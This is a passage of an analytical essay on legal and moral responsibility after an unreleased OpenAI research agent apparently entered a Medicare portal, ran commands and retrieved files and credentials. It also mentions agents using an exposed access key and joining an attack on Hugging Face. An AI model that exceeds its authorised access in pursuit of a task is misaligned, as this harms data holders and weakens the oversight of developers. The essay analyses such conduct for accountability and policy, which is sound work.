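Strict liability also requires proof of harm, even though it doesn't require proof of carelessness. If the tiger walks through the neighbour's garden and goes home without causing any harm, the owner owes nothing. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) offers a partial answer by proposing that courts award punitive damages for a modest harm when the same conduct risked a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. That might suit the Hugging Face attack, but a question about health spending seems unlikely to have risked such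 a disaster, unless a court considered everything else the same model might have done with an open internet connection.

### Employees and software

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. If an OpenAI engineer carelessly gave the Medicare agent too much access, OpenAI would be liable for the engineer's negligence. But a claimant would still have to prove that negligence and have suffered a loss.

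Australian law offers little support for the more ambitious argument that the agent itself was like an employee. In Bird v DP (2024), the High Court held that a Catholic diocese was not vicariously liable for a priest's abuse of a child, because the priest was not its employee. Having declined to extend vicarious liability to the priest's case, the court is unlikely to extend it to software.

Companies are sometimes held liable for what their software does because they failed to take reasonable care, even if they intended no harm. In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay because the airline itself had not taken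 reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

Mihailis Diamantis, whose work Slabe discusses, would change the rule so that an AI system's conduct counts as a company's own when the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. OpenAI controlled the Medicare agent and wanted the results of the test, so the access would count as OpenAI's act. Slabe calls the idea elegant but objects that a developer with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none. Diamantis would also have courts infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, but Slabe doubts that prosecutors could easily prove such a pattern. The proposal is stronger in civil negligence claims, where state of mind matters much less.

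### Defective products

A manufacturer is liable for injury that a defective product causes, usually without proof that anyone was careless. The Australian Consumer Law counts computer software as goods, and goods have a safety defect if they are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. An agent that enters government servers when someone asks it for a statistic arguably has a safety defect.

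The claim fails anyway because the manufacturer must have supplied the goods in trade or commerce, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model for its own purposes. Compensation is also limited to injured people and damage to property of a kind meant for private use, which does not include a government server.

Europe's rules are newer but have similar limits. From 9 December 2026, a revised EU directive expressly applies product liability to software, including AI. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product can count as its manufacturer, which could affect deployers who retrain a model. The directive also covers the destruction or corruption of data, but this does not include data that an agent reads and leaves intact. Only private individuals can claim, and not for data they use professionally.

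### Personal data

*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, considers both privacy law and criminal law. Privacy law is useful here because a regulator can enforce it without waiting for a victim to sue.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, most duties fall on the controller, whoever decides the purposes and means of processing personal data. With an AI agent, one party may decide the purposes and another the means. When the accounting firm's employee asks for a supplier's prices, the firm decides the purpose, because the employee works for it, and the means, because it chose and connected the agent. The firm is therefore probably the controller, and the developer that rents out the model may be only a processor, which handles data on the controller's instructions. A processor that uses the data for its own ends becomes a controller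 for that use.

The definition is harder to apply if the agent brings back patients' names along with the prices, because nobody at the firm decided to collect names. A regulator would have the better argument if the firm denied that this was its processing, because the firm chose a means that collects more than anyone asked for, and a controller must build data protection into the tools it chooses. Even so, a regulator can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement, as the EU's Court of Justice held in Deutsche Wohnen (2023).

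None of this applies to the Medicare access, because program files and totals for groups of people are not personal data. Australian privacy law has the same limit, but differs slightly in placing duties on organisations that collect or hold personal information. Since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but only intentional or reckless ones. If the agent had taken patient records, Services Australia would have had to answer for its own security as well. The WorkOS records did include details of individual people, so they would be a much more natural case for a privacy regulator.

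### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin regard AI programs as risky agents without intentions, and want the law to judge them by objective standards. The law could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. It could also disregard intention and either require reasonable care or impose strict liability. Under any of these rules, the people and companies behind the program would bear the legal consequences.

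The Medicare facts fit this approach well. If a human research assistant at OpenAI had done what the agent did while searching for health statistics, hardly anyone would call it reasonable. The court would not have to decide what the agent understood, and the company could not defend itself by arguing that its software had no mind.

The main objection is to the presumed intention, because it lets a court convict someone for a state of mind that nobody had. English law once presumed intention in human defendants. In DPP v Smith (1960), a driver sped away with a policeman clinging to his car, and the policeman fell off and died. The House of Lords upheld a murder conviction on the basis of what a reasonable person would have foreseen, whatever Smith himself had foreseen. The High Court of Australia refused to follow the decision, and the British Parliament reversed the presumption in 1967.

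A person or company would pay the fine or get the criminal record, which weakens any reply from Ayres and Balkin that a presumption does no injustice to software. Their approach is much easier to accept in civil law, where reasonable care is already the normal standard. But Services Australia would still have to show a loss, as it would in negligence.

### O'Keefe's law-following agents

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose intervening earlier, when a developer designs the agent. They argue that agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to break a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even if the user wants them to. Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can read the statutes themselves. The paper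 also proposes that the law impose duties directly on agents, which would not require giving them rights.

A law-following agent in the Medicare portal would have checked its next step against Australia's computer offences. It might have stopped, making a rule about who pays unnecessary. But it might have decided that the files were not "restricted data" and carried on, since lawyers are also unsure about that. A developer would do better to have the agent treat doubtful access as forbidden, even though it would sometimes refuse needlessly.

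A more basic objection is that no developer can yet guarantee that an agent will obey. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway. This is a reason to doubt that the design will work soon, and perhaps also a reason for a legislature to specify what happens when it fails.

### Australia's rapid review

On 24 September 2026, the day Albanese announced the Medicare incident, the government published instructions for an official review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* attribute the incident to a non-public OpenAI model "undertaking mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". They direct the reviewers to consider, among other things, whether current offences, liabilities, penalties and enforcement mechanisms are "sufficient and effective".

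The department ran the review with several other bodies, including the Australian Signals Directorate and Services Australia. Including Services Australia was sensible because it was involved in the events, but it also had an interest in how the review described its website. Outsiders cannot judge whether this interest affected the review because the government has kept the full report secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

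On 10 November, the government released a list of 18 recommendations and accepted them all. Under Recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department is to consider options for criminal law reform, in consultation with the Australian Federal Police and others. The options include criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a standalone "failure to prevent" offence. As quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the offence would cover a developer whose model "engages in harmful conduct" if the developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop the harm.

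The government accepted a recommendation to consider options, so it has committed only to considering them, which is less than some headlines suggest. The recommendations on reporting incidents in the same list are similarly tentative.

At the press conference Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cybersecurity, objected to any argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". In most legal systems, a person who kills someone with a gun they thought was empty is not a murderer, but may well be guilty of manslaughter, because anyone who handles a gun ought to check it. Burke's analogy therefore supports an offence based on carelessness rather than one with no fault element. It is also a little unfair to developers, because they can't check what an agent will do when a website refuses it as quickly as a person can check whether a gun is loaded.

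### The planned regulator

The government also announced a new AI safety regulator, and its plans for this are firmer than those for the criminal law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which draws on the Guardian and Reuters, the government intends to introduce the legislation in Parliament in 2027. Frontier AI companies (those with the most advanced models) would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks, notify the government quickly of incidents, and let outsiders evaluate their models. The country's AI Safety Institute would do the assessments, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties", though the government had not said how large.

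These duties fit the Medicare facts better than any of the civil claims do. A regulator could ask why OpenAI ran a model on the open internet without its usual safeguards, and penalise the company for weak controls even if the agent had done no harm. It would not have to show that Services Australia lost money or that anyone's records leaked.

A regulator would need people to do the testing, and Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The rules would also apply only to frontier companies, so they would apparently not cover a researcher who runs somebody else's model, as in the WorkOS case. Angela Colantuono of the software company SAP, quoted in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, complained that the frontier debate had drawn attention from the AI already running inside businesses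 and government agencies. SAP sells that kind of AI, but her point is fair, because a badly configured agent can do damage without being at the frontier.

### No criminal penalties for OpenAI

Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. When a journalist asked Albanese whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The Associated Press wrote the same day that it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

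*Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), from late November, and *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report from early December, both still described the criminal law changes as proposals. The Taiwanese report mentions no charge against OpenAI. A new offence would almost certainly apply only to conduct after it came into force, so it would not reopen the case.

### Failure-to-prevent offences for bribery and fraud

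The idea of punishing a company for failing to prevent wrongdoing comes from British bribery law. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, a commercial organisation is guilty if a person who performs services for it bribes someone to win business or an advantage for it, even if its directors did not know about the bribe. The organisation has a defence if it proves it had "adequate procedures" to prevent such bribes.

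The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 extended the idea to fraud. Section 199 applies only to large organisations, and the person who committed the fraud must generally have intended to benefit the organisation or its clients. The organisation has a defence if it proves on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) that it had "reasonable" procedures to prevent fraud. The earlier defence required "adequate" procedures, although procedures that failed to stop a bribe were in one sense inadequate. "Reasonable" avoids this problem, but lawyers doubt that the two tests differ much in practice.

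Australia already has an offence of this type. Since September 2024, its Criminal Code has made a company guilty if an associate bribes a foreign official for the company's gain, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures.

In all three offences, a person or another company has committed a crime, and the prosecutor must prove that crime, including its fault element. This requirement cannot be copied for AI agents, because they cannot commit crimes. 葉 notes that the Australian proposal therefore goes further than the British model, because the penalty would depend on what the AI model did rather than on an existing offence such as bribery.

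Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, published a more detailed version in August. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove that it took care.

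| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove | Does it need an underlying crime? | How the company avoids conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Bribery Act 2010, section 7 | A bribe, by someone performing services for the organisation | Yes | It proves adequate procedures |
| UK: 2023 Act, section 199 | Fraud, by someone associated with a large organisation | Yes | It proves reasonable procedures |
| Australia: foreign bribery, since 2024 | Bribery of a foreign official, by an associate | Yes | It proves adequate procedures |
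| Slabe's proposal | Harm above a threshold, from a system the company developed and deployed | No | It proves reasonable precautions and due diligence |
| Australia: option in recommendation 8 | Harmful conduct by a model the company developed | Apparently not | Reasonable steps; who must prove them is undecided |

The last row leaves open who would have the burden of proof. 葉 reads the proposal as making a company liable unless it could prove that it took sufficient precautions. The published wording could equally require the prosecutor to prove that the company failed to take reasonable steps, which would be difficult because OpenAI has the transcripts and the records of who approved what.

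RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes a proposed British amendment under which companies that develop or supply chatbots might be responsible when people use them for illegal and harmful activity. The Australian proposal instead concerns what a product does without being asked.

### Whether the new offence would cover the Medicare access

Albanese also avoided a direct answer when a journalist asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws. OpenAI developed the model, and a prosecutor would have plenty to fault in its precautions, since it ran the agent without the safeguards of its public models and apparently noticed nothing at the time. The case would be weaker on harm, because Albanese himself called the direct implications of the incident "minor". Slabe's version has a threshold, so it would probably not cover the incident.

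Recommendation 8 is worded more broadly, because it refers to "harmful conduct" without a threshold. Unauthorised entry to a government server could therefore count as harmful in itself. If it did, the recommendation would in effect create a computer trespass offence for developers that doesn't require knowledge, and Parliament would presumably want to say so openly. If it didn't, the offence would not cover the incident that prompted it, and only the regulator could respond to a similar incident in future.

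### The gap that intent leaves

The argument for the offence is that companies can now set off conduct that would be criminal if a person did it, yet escape liability because no person intended it. Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer whom Taylor quotes, says that no present offence covers harm by AI "without human intent or negligence". The proposal would not fully cover such harm, since a company that took every reasonable step would still be innocent. It would cover carelessness, which is now seldom criminal unless somebody dies. Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, under which employers can face fines in the tens of millions for a death caused by negligence.

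Slabe also argues that damages only move money between two parties, while a conviction publicly condemns the conduct and can support orders to withdraw a model or rebuild a compliance programme. A regulator with strong powers could do some of this too. The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks that fines have little effect on such wealthy companies and that the people in charge should be criminally liable. But for a failure-to-prevent offence, courts usually convict the company, not its executives, and impose a fine, so the offence would not satisfy Walsh without further provisions.

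Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, expects civil penalties to be "much more useful". He draws a comparison with workplace safety law, where unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. Under that scheme, failing to take reasonable steps would lead to a civil penalty. This seems the better approach for incidents like the Medicare one, with the criminal offence kept for serious harm.

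### Uncertain standards, testing and concealment

A company can only take reasonable steps if it knows roughly what they are. British companies get official guidance on preventing bribery and fraud, and businesses have dealt with dishonest people for centuries. Nobody has comparable experience with agents, and a precaution that is unusual now may be obvious six months later. Michael Duffy of Monash University, who welcomes the reform, expects that it will be hard to prove fault and to work out which harms were foreseeable. The planned AI standards could help if the offence treated compliance with them as strong evidence of reasonable steps. Otherwise a jury would decide after the event whether the company's steps were reasonable, after hearing expert witnesses from both sides.

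Developers may also worry that the offence would punish testing, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's best-known incidents happened during tests. A company that never tested for dangerous behaviour would have fewer incidents to explain, at least until its customers encountered that behaviour. But it would also struggle to prove that it took reasonable steps, because testing is one of the most obvious. The offence is more likely to change how companies test, by giving them a strong reason to use copies of government websites instead of real ones. That change would be mostly desirable, although an agent may behave differently on a copy.

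The objection that should worry the government most is that this kind of liability could encourage concealment. The British experience casts doubt on Slabe's claim that a lab which takes safety seriously enough "would have little to worry about". In 2016 prosecutors had a case against Skansen Interiors, a London refurbishment company with about 30 employees, because its new chief executive had discovered suspicious payments and reported them to the police. The company argued that its simple controls were adequate for its size, but a jury convicted it in 2018. The judge imposed no punishment because Skansen was by then dormant and had no assets.

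British prosecutors can soften this by offering a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge if the company cooperates, pays a penalty and reforms. Australia created its foreign bribery offence without such a scheme. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access by searching its own records months after the event, when no one outside the company had connected OpenAI with the portal. Under the new offence, the company's lawyers would have had an obvious reason to advise against that search.

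## Moral responsibility when no person chose the access

A court can hold OpenAI liable only for an offence or a civil wrong that the law recognises, but people may reasonably blame a company that no prosecutor could charge. The Medicare access is also hard to judge morally, because nobody at OpenAI decided that an agent should enter the server.

### Causing, blame, answering and repair

Suppose a two-year-old pulls a vase off a shop shelf and breaks it while her father turns to pay. She is too young to blame, and her father was as careful as anyone could expect. But the shopkeeper can fairly look to him, rather than to another customer, for an explanation and an apology, and many people would expect him to offer to pay for the vase.

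A person may therefore have to answer for an outcome, or repair it, without being to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) draws a similar distinction between causal, moral and role responsibility. Role responsibility comes with a position, such as being a parent or a lifeguard. The father has to answer for the vase because he is a parent.

OpenAI has accepted that it must answer for the Medicare access. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it admits that its models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and apologises. Kwon travelled from the United States to face the parliamentary committee. He called the access accidental but said the company's response "was not good enough", as Information Age reported, so he accepted blame for the response and not for the access itself. OpenAI can consistently apologise for the access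 and call it accidental, since people often apologise for accidents. It has done less about repair. It offered to brief the agency's security staff and has tightened its own safeguards, but neither step gives the staff back the time they spent investigating.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines do some things for which nobody is to blame. The argument has three steps:

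1. People are to blame for an act only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. The people who build and operate a learning machine lack control and foresight over some of what it does.
3. So nobody is to blame for those acts.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns by trial and error how to move people around an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer built the system properly, but the system had since changed its own settings, so the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Matthias thinks such errors are unavoidable in a machine that learns this way, however good the programmer.

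The Medicare agent fits this description fairly well. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, quotes the company's account that the agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. As far as anyone has reported, no engineer told the model to enter a server if the figure was hard to find.

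Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for what they could not control, but he did not mean this as an excuse for technology companies. He thought society had to find some way to close the responsibility gap because it could not do without learning machines. According to The Irish Times (2023), he believes that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Blame for taking the risk

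The usual reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to take the risk, even if nobody chose the act. A man who lets off fireworks beside a dry field can't know whether a barn will burn, or which one, but hardly anyone would accept that as an excuse if one did. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that everyday ideas about accountability can deal with new technology. In a related argument about military robots, Johannes Himmelreich wrote in 2019 that a commander may not know exactly what an autonomous weapon will do, but still controls whether to send it, and so has some control over whether it does harm.

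Matthias considered a version of this reply in a footnote, where he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but called this "a different point". Blame for selling a risky lift is indeed different from blame for the wait on the 34th floor. But the executive presumably wants to know whether anybody did something wrong, and somebody may have.

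In another footnote, Matthias writes, less convincingly, that statistics about how well lifts perform are no help with responsibility, because they can't guarantee that a lift will make no errors. That may be fair for a single lift. But a developer that had measured how often its agents misbehave could predict that some of their billions of runs would go wrong, even without knowing which.

Matthias thought society could not do without some kinds of work, such as diagnosing lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. The Medicare run was not that kind of work either. OpenAI wanted to train and test a model on research questions, and it could have tried using saved copies of websites.

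The reply supports blame only if the risk was unreasonable. Suppose a developer tested an agent thoroughly, restricted its access and watched it closely, and the agent still got into somebody's server. Nobody would be to blame, so Matthias would be right that there was a gap. But people already accept gaps like this. Matthias notes that if a technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm, society bears the cost and blames nobody. Like the father in the shop, the careful developer would still have to answer for its agent and repair any damage.

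OpenAI was not that careful. It ran an experimental model on the internet without its full safeguards, despite the warning signs in May. It is fair to blame the company for carelessness, but that is less serious than deliberately breaking into a government website.

### Many people with a small share

Maximilian Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. In his view, many people are responsible for the harm, and the difficulty is deciding what to do about so many. At OpenAI, someone chose the research questions, others decided which safeguards to leave off and how much of the internet the model could reach, and still others knew about the trouble in May.

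Each of them could say that their own part was harmless. A researcher who compiles questions about health spending has done nothing wrong, and a dozen innocent contributions don't together amount to wrongdoing. But some of these contributions look less innocent given what colleagues knew, and managers are responsible for bringing that knowledge together. If nobody at OpenAI was responsible for asking whether this model should be on the open internet, the people who assigned the jobs are to blame for that.

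When many people share responsibility, it can look from outside as if no one is responsible, because each can point to someone else. An article on AIhub warns that explaining a failure by a system's autonomy "redirects scrutiny away from the human decisions" about its training, permissions and deployment. OpenAI's statement is open to this criticism. In the passages that Gibson quotes, the model "discovered a way to gain non-public access" and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". OpenAI also admits in the statement that the model lacked the full safeguards, but it says much more about what the model did than about who decided to run it that way.

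*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a responsibility gap with two more precise ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Separating knowledge from control is helpful. Outsiders don't know which employees made the decisions at OpenAI, but their ignorance is not evidence that nobody was to blame.

Some of the disagreement is about what blame is. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect it to an older dispute about reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have towards those who treat them badly or well. An analyst at Services Australia who worked overnight on the incident could reasonably resent OpenAI's carelessness. Resenting the agent would make little sense unless it could understand the complaint. Philosophers who think that blame essentially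 involves resentment are therefore more likely to find a responsibility gap than those who think it is mostly a demand for an explanation, which OpenAI can always give.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what a system would have to be like for people to remain responsible for what it does. They write mainly about weapons but also discuss self-driving cars. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it responds to reasons and is their own. A woman with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to act on it, so she fails the first requirement. A victim of brainwashing fails the second.

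Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these requirements into two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. Its behavior must change when those reasons or facts change, so one correct result is not enough. One of their examples is a program that seemed to have learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs but was actually detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

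There were good reasons for the Medicare agent to stop. The site had refused it access, the files were not public, and finding out the cost of skin medicines did not justify an intrusion. OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. An agent that tracked these reasons would have given up or looked for a published figure elsewhere. According to Albanese, this one kept trying other ways in. It seems to have tracked whether it had the figure, much as the program tracked snow.

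The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and gets the unlawful attack he wanted, the weapon has tracked his reasons and he is to blame. If OpenAI had rewarded this model for finding answers by any means, the agent arguably tracked the company's real priorities well, and the company would be more to blame. There is no public evidence that it did so. By OpenAI's stated standard, the agent failed the condition in this run, though a single run can't show how reliably the model responds to such reasons in general.

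Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of an earlier decision to drink before driving.

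It is hard to tell whether anyone at OpenAI met this condition, because the company has not said who approved the run. The people who knew most about how agents stray may have had nothing to do with health questions, while the researcher who started the run may have thought the model was harmless. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar split in an army, where the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders agree but overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody meets the tracing condition and that there is arguably a responsibility gap.

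That seems too generous to the programmers. The definition requires only that they be in a position to understand that others may hold them to account, and people who program weapons surely are. If they had to be actually aware of it, they could avoid responsibility by not thinking about it. Somebody at OpenAI probably also met the condition, since whoever could approve an experimental model for use on the internet could also have asked what other models had been doing there. If the condition does require actual awareness, as the army example suggests, perhaps nobody met it, and the company's leaders would then be to blame for organising the work badly.

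Tracking and tracing are also meant to guide designers, who can change a system's surroundings as well as the system. For example, a city could give self-driving cars their own lanes if the cars can't yet deal safely with cyclists. OpenAI's new network restrictions work in a similar way, because an agent that doesn't reliably stop when it is denied access will reach fewer websites that might deny it.

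### The unlocked door

Blame also depends on whether the access was wrong at all. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that the agent might not have needed to bypass any security, because the portal let guests in without a login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, could not see why "an AI agent reading a website" deserved so much attention.

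Poor security does not give anyone permission to access data. A common analogy is that a neighbour who leaves the front door unlocked hasn't entitled anyone to walk in and read the letters on the table. However, a house is a poor comparison for a website that exists to give the public information.

A public library with an unlocked staff office behind the desk is a better comparison. A visitor who wanders into the office by mistake has done nothing wrong, but one who tries the door after asking to go in and being refused several times has. If that visitor also starts using the librarian's computer, it hardly matters whether the door was locked. OpenAI's statement of 28 September, published after Ciaran Martin's comment, suggests that the agent did something roughly comparable. It ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files and credentials, although the company's first notice had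 reported no evidence of access to credentials.

The analogy is less useful for another incident in the same statement. OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key to a reporting system of the Victorian Agency for Health Information and used it to retrieve settings and totals from surveys. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information was meant to be accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies. The analogy can't establish what those policies allowed, even though using a key left in a lock sounds worse than pushing an open door.

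### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity instead holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. These norms depend on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor to consult a specialist if necessary. A doctor who tells the patient's employer violates those norms, whether or not the medical file was locked.

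By this standard, the agent did nothing wrong in obtaining a figure for average spending, because Services Australia compiles such figures for the public. There could be an exception for a community so small that the average reveals what one patient was prescribed. The credentials are different because they exist to let particular people in, so any outsider is the wrong recipient. The program files are harder to assess because Nissenbaum's theory is about personal information, and these files are not about anyone. The agency has good reasons to keep them to itself, but they concern security rather than privacy.

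Some norms are bad, such as a department's habit of hiding embarrassing spending figures. Nissenbaum would therefore also judge a norm by how well it serves the purposes of its setting, so the department could not defend its habit just by saying it had always done this. With AI agents, the problem is instead that there are few established norms about what they may read. A patient who is happy for medical researchers to study anonymised records may not accept a developer's test agent reading them.

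### Harmless wrongs and lawful ones

On a harm-based view, access to data is wrong only if it harms someone or risks doing so, so reading average spending on skin medicines wrongs almost nobody. The incident did cause disruption, since analysts at Services Australia worked overnight to investigate, according to Information Age, and the public could not use the portal while it was offline. But the agency would have had to fix the flaw anyway, and it was better to hear about it from OpenAI than discover that a criminal had used it.

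The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein has a well-known example against this view. A stranger lets himself into your house while you are out, takes a nap in your bed and leaves everything as it was. You never find out, and you are no worse off. Most people still think he has wronged you, because you have the right to decide who comes into your house.

Services Australia has a weaker claim against intrusion than a householder, because it has no private life and holds its statistics for the public. But it still needs to decide who can run commands on its computers, since people rely on the data they hold. The access was therefore a wrong, though a fairly small one. The more serious complaint against OpenAI is that it exposed other people's computers to an agent it had not made safe, without asking their owners.

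The law doesn't follow any of these views consistently. Daniel Cuthbert's conviction for testing a charity website shows that access can be criminal even if it does almost no harm. Access can also be lawful but wrong. Suppose an addiction clinic accidentally posts its appointment list on an open web page. Australia's basic offence covers only data behind an access control system, so a neighbour who reads the list out of curiosity may not be committing an offence under that provision, but still wrongs the people on the list. An agent that copied their names into a report on waiting times would wrong them too, even if its user had asked only for the times.

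Developers therefore can't rely on either standard alone, because an agent that checked only for computer crime might collect the clinic's list, and one that checked only for harm might stay in the Medicare portal.

### File names and patient records

Two hypothetical developers run the same model on the same question about medical spending, with the same internet connection and the same safeguards missing. One agent gets into a server and finds a list of file names. The other gets into a different server and copies patient records into its answer. Neither developer knew where its agent would go, but most people would be much angrier with the second developer.

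People seem to judge one another partly by results they don't control. Philosophers call this moral luck, a term from a 1976 exchange between Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Nagel's example is a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop, he will blame himself for the death. He would have been just as negligent if no child had appeared, but he would have had much less to reproach himself for.

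If blame requires control, as Matthias assumes, then the two developers are equally to blame, because they controlled the same things. This principle is often used to defend developers, but here it counts against the first one, whose agent found only file names by luck. The developers differ in what they caused and in what they have to do next. The second has to answer to patients and has far more to repair, and the fact that a competitor was just as careless does not excuse it.

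Outsiders rarely know how a developer configured its agent, so they can often reasonably treat a bad result, such as a leak of patient records, as evidence of a bad decision. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because the configurations are identical. A harmless result is also weak evidence that a configuration was safe.

OpenAI was probably lucky in June, though not entirely, because a question about average spending is more likely to lead to a statistics website than to a hospital's records. A different question might have led the same model somewhere much worse. Luck explains one run better than it explains billions, because over that many runs the results depend mostly on how the developer trained, equipped and supervised its agents.

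## What disclosure by the developer changes

When OpenAI found the record of the Medicare access in August, it could not undo the access, but it could choose whom to tell, how soon and in how much detail. Much of the Australian government's anger was about those choices. A developer can be at fault for handling disclosure badly, though disclosure can't settle who was responsible for what happened in June.

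### Whom a developer can tell

An agent can identify itself to a website before it asks for anything. Programs that visit websites usually send a short label stating what they are, but a program can send a false one. A digital signature is more reliable because the site can use it to check that a request comes from the company it names. OpenAI's public ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Identification lets the data holder decide whether to admit the agent and gives it someone to contact if the agent misbehaves.

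Disclosure does not give an agent permission to access non-public data. It also makes the agent easier for websites to block, which may be why some companies avoid it. Amazon alleged that Perplexity's and Meta's shopping assistants both failed to identify themselves. If websites block every agent that identifies itself but let in disguised ones, developers will have a reason to disguise their agents.

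No published account mentions the Medicare agent identifying itself. If it had done so and somebody had read the server's logs, Services Australia could have asked OpenAI about the visit in June. If the agents scanning the UN data hub had identified themselves, Rowan H-J would not have needed to compare network addresses with wiki edits to work out whose they were.

After an access, the data holder needs a quick notice, even an unpolished one, so that it can close the flaw, change any exposed passwords and look for other intruders. A regulator needs reports so that it can compare incidents across organisations, which no single victim can do. For example, Services Australia could not have known in June that OpenAI's agents had also visited three other Australian public bodies.

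Publishing an incident informs people who weren't told directly. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found intrusions at three more organisations. But publishing details of a flaw before the data holder has fixed it helps criminals, so publication normally comes last.

### From June to September

The documents tabled in the Australian parliament give dates for most of the steps. According to Information Age, the agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address the agency provides for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that address once a day and found the email at 2.12 pm on 11 September, about 35 and a half hours after it arrived.

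After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the agency's cybersecurity staff began checking whether the flaw was real, and its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other executives "an initial heads-up". The staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate the same day. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), although the email had offered a briefing twelve days earlier. Albanese announced the incident on 24 September.

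| Step | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Access to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email to Services Australia reading it | 10 to 11 September | 1 day |
| Reading to public announcement | 11 to 24 September | 13 days |
| Total | 19 June to 24 September | 97 days |

Many reports give 84 days between the access and the email. The 84 days are counted from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. If both events are dated in the same country's time, the gap is 83 days.

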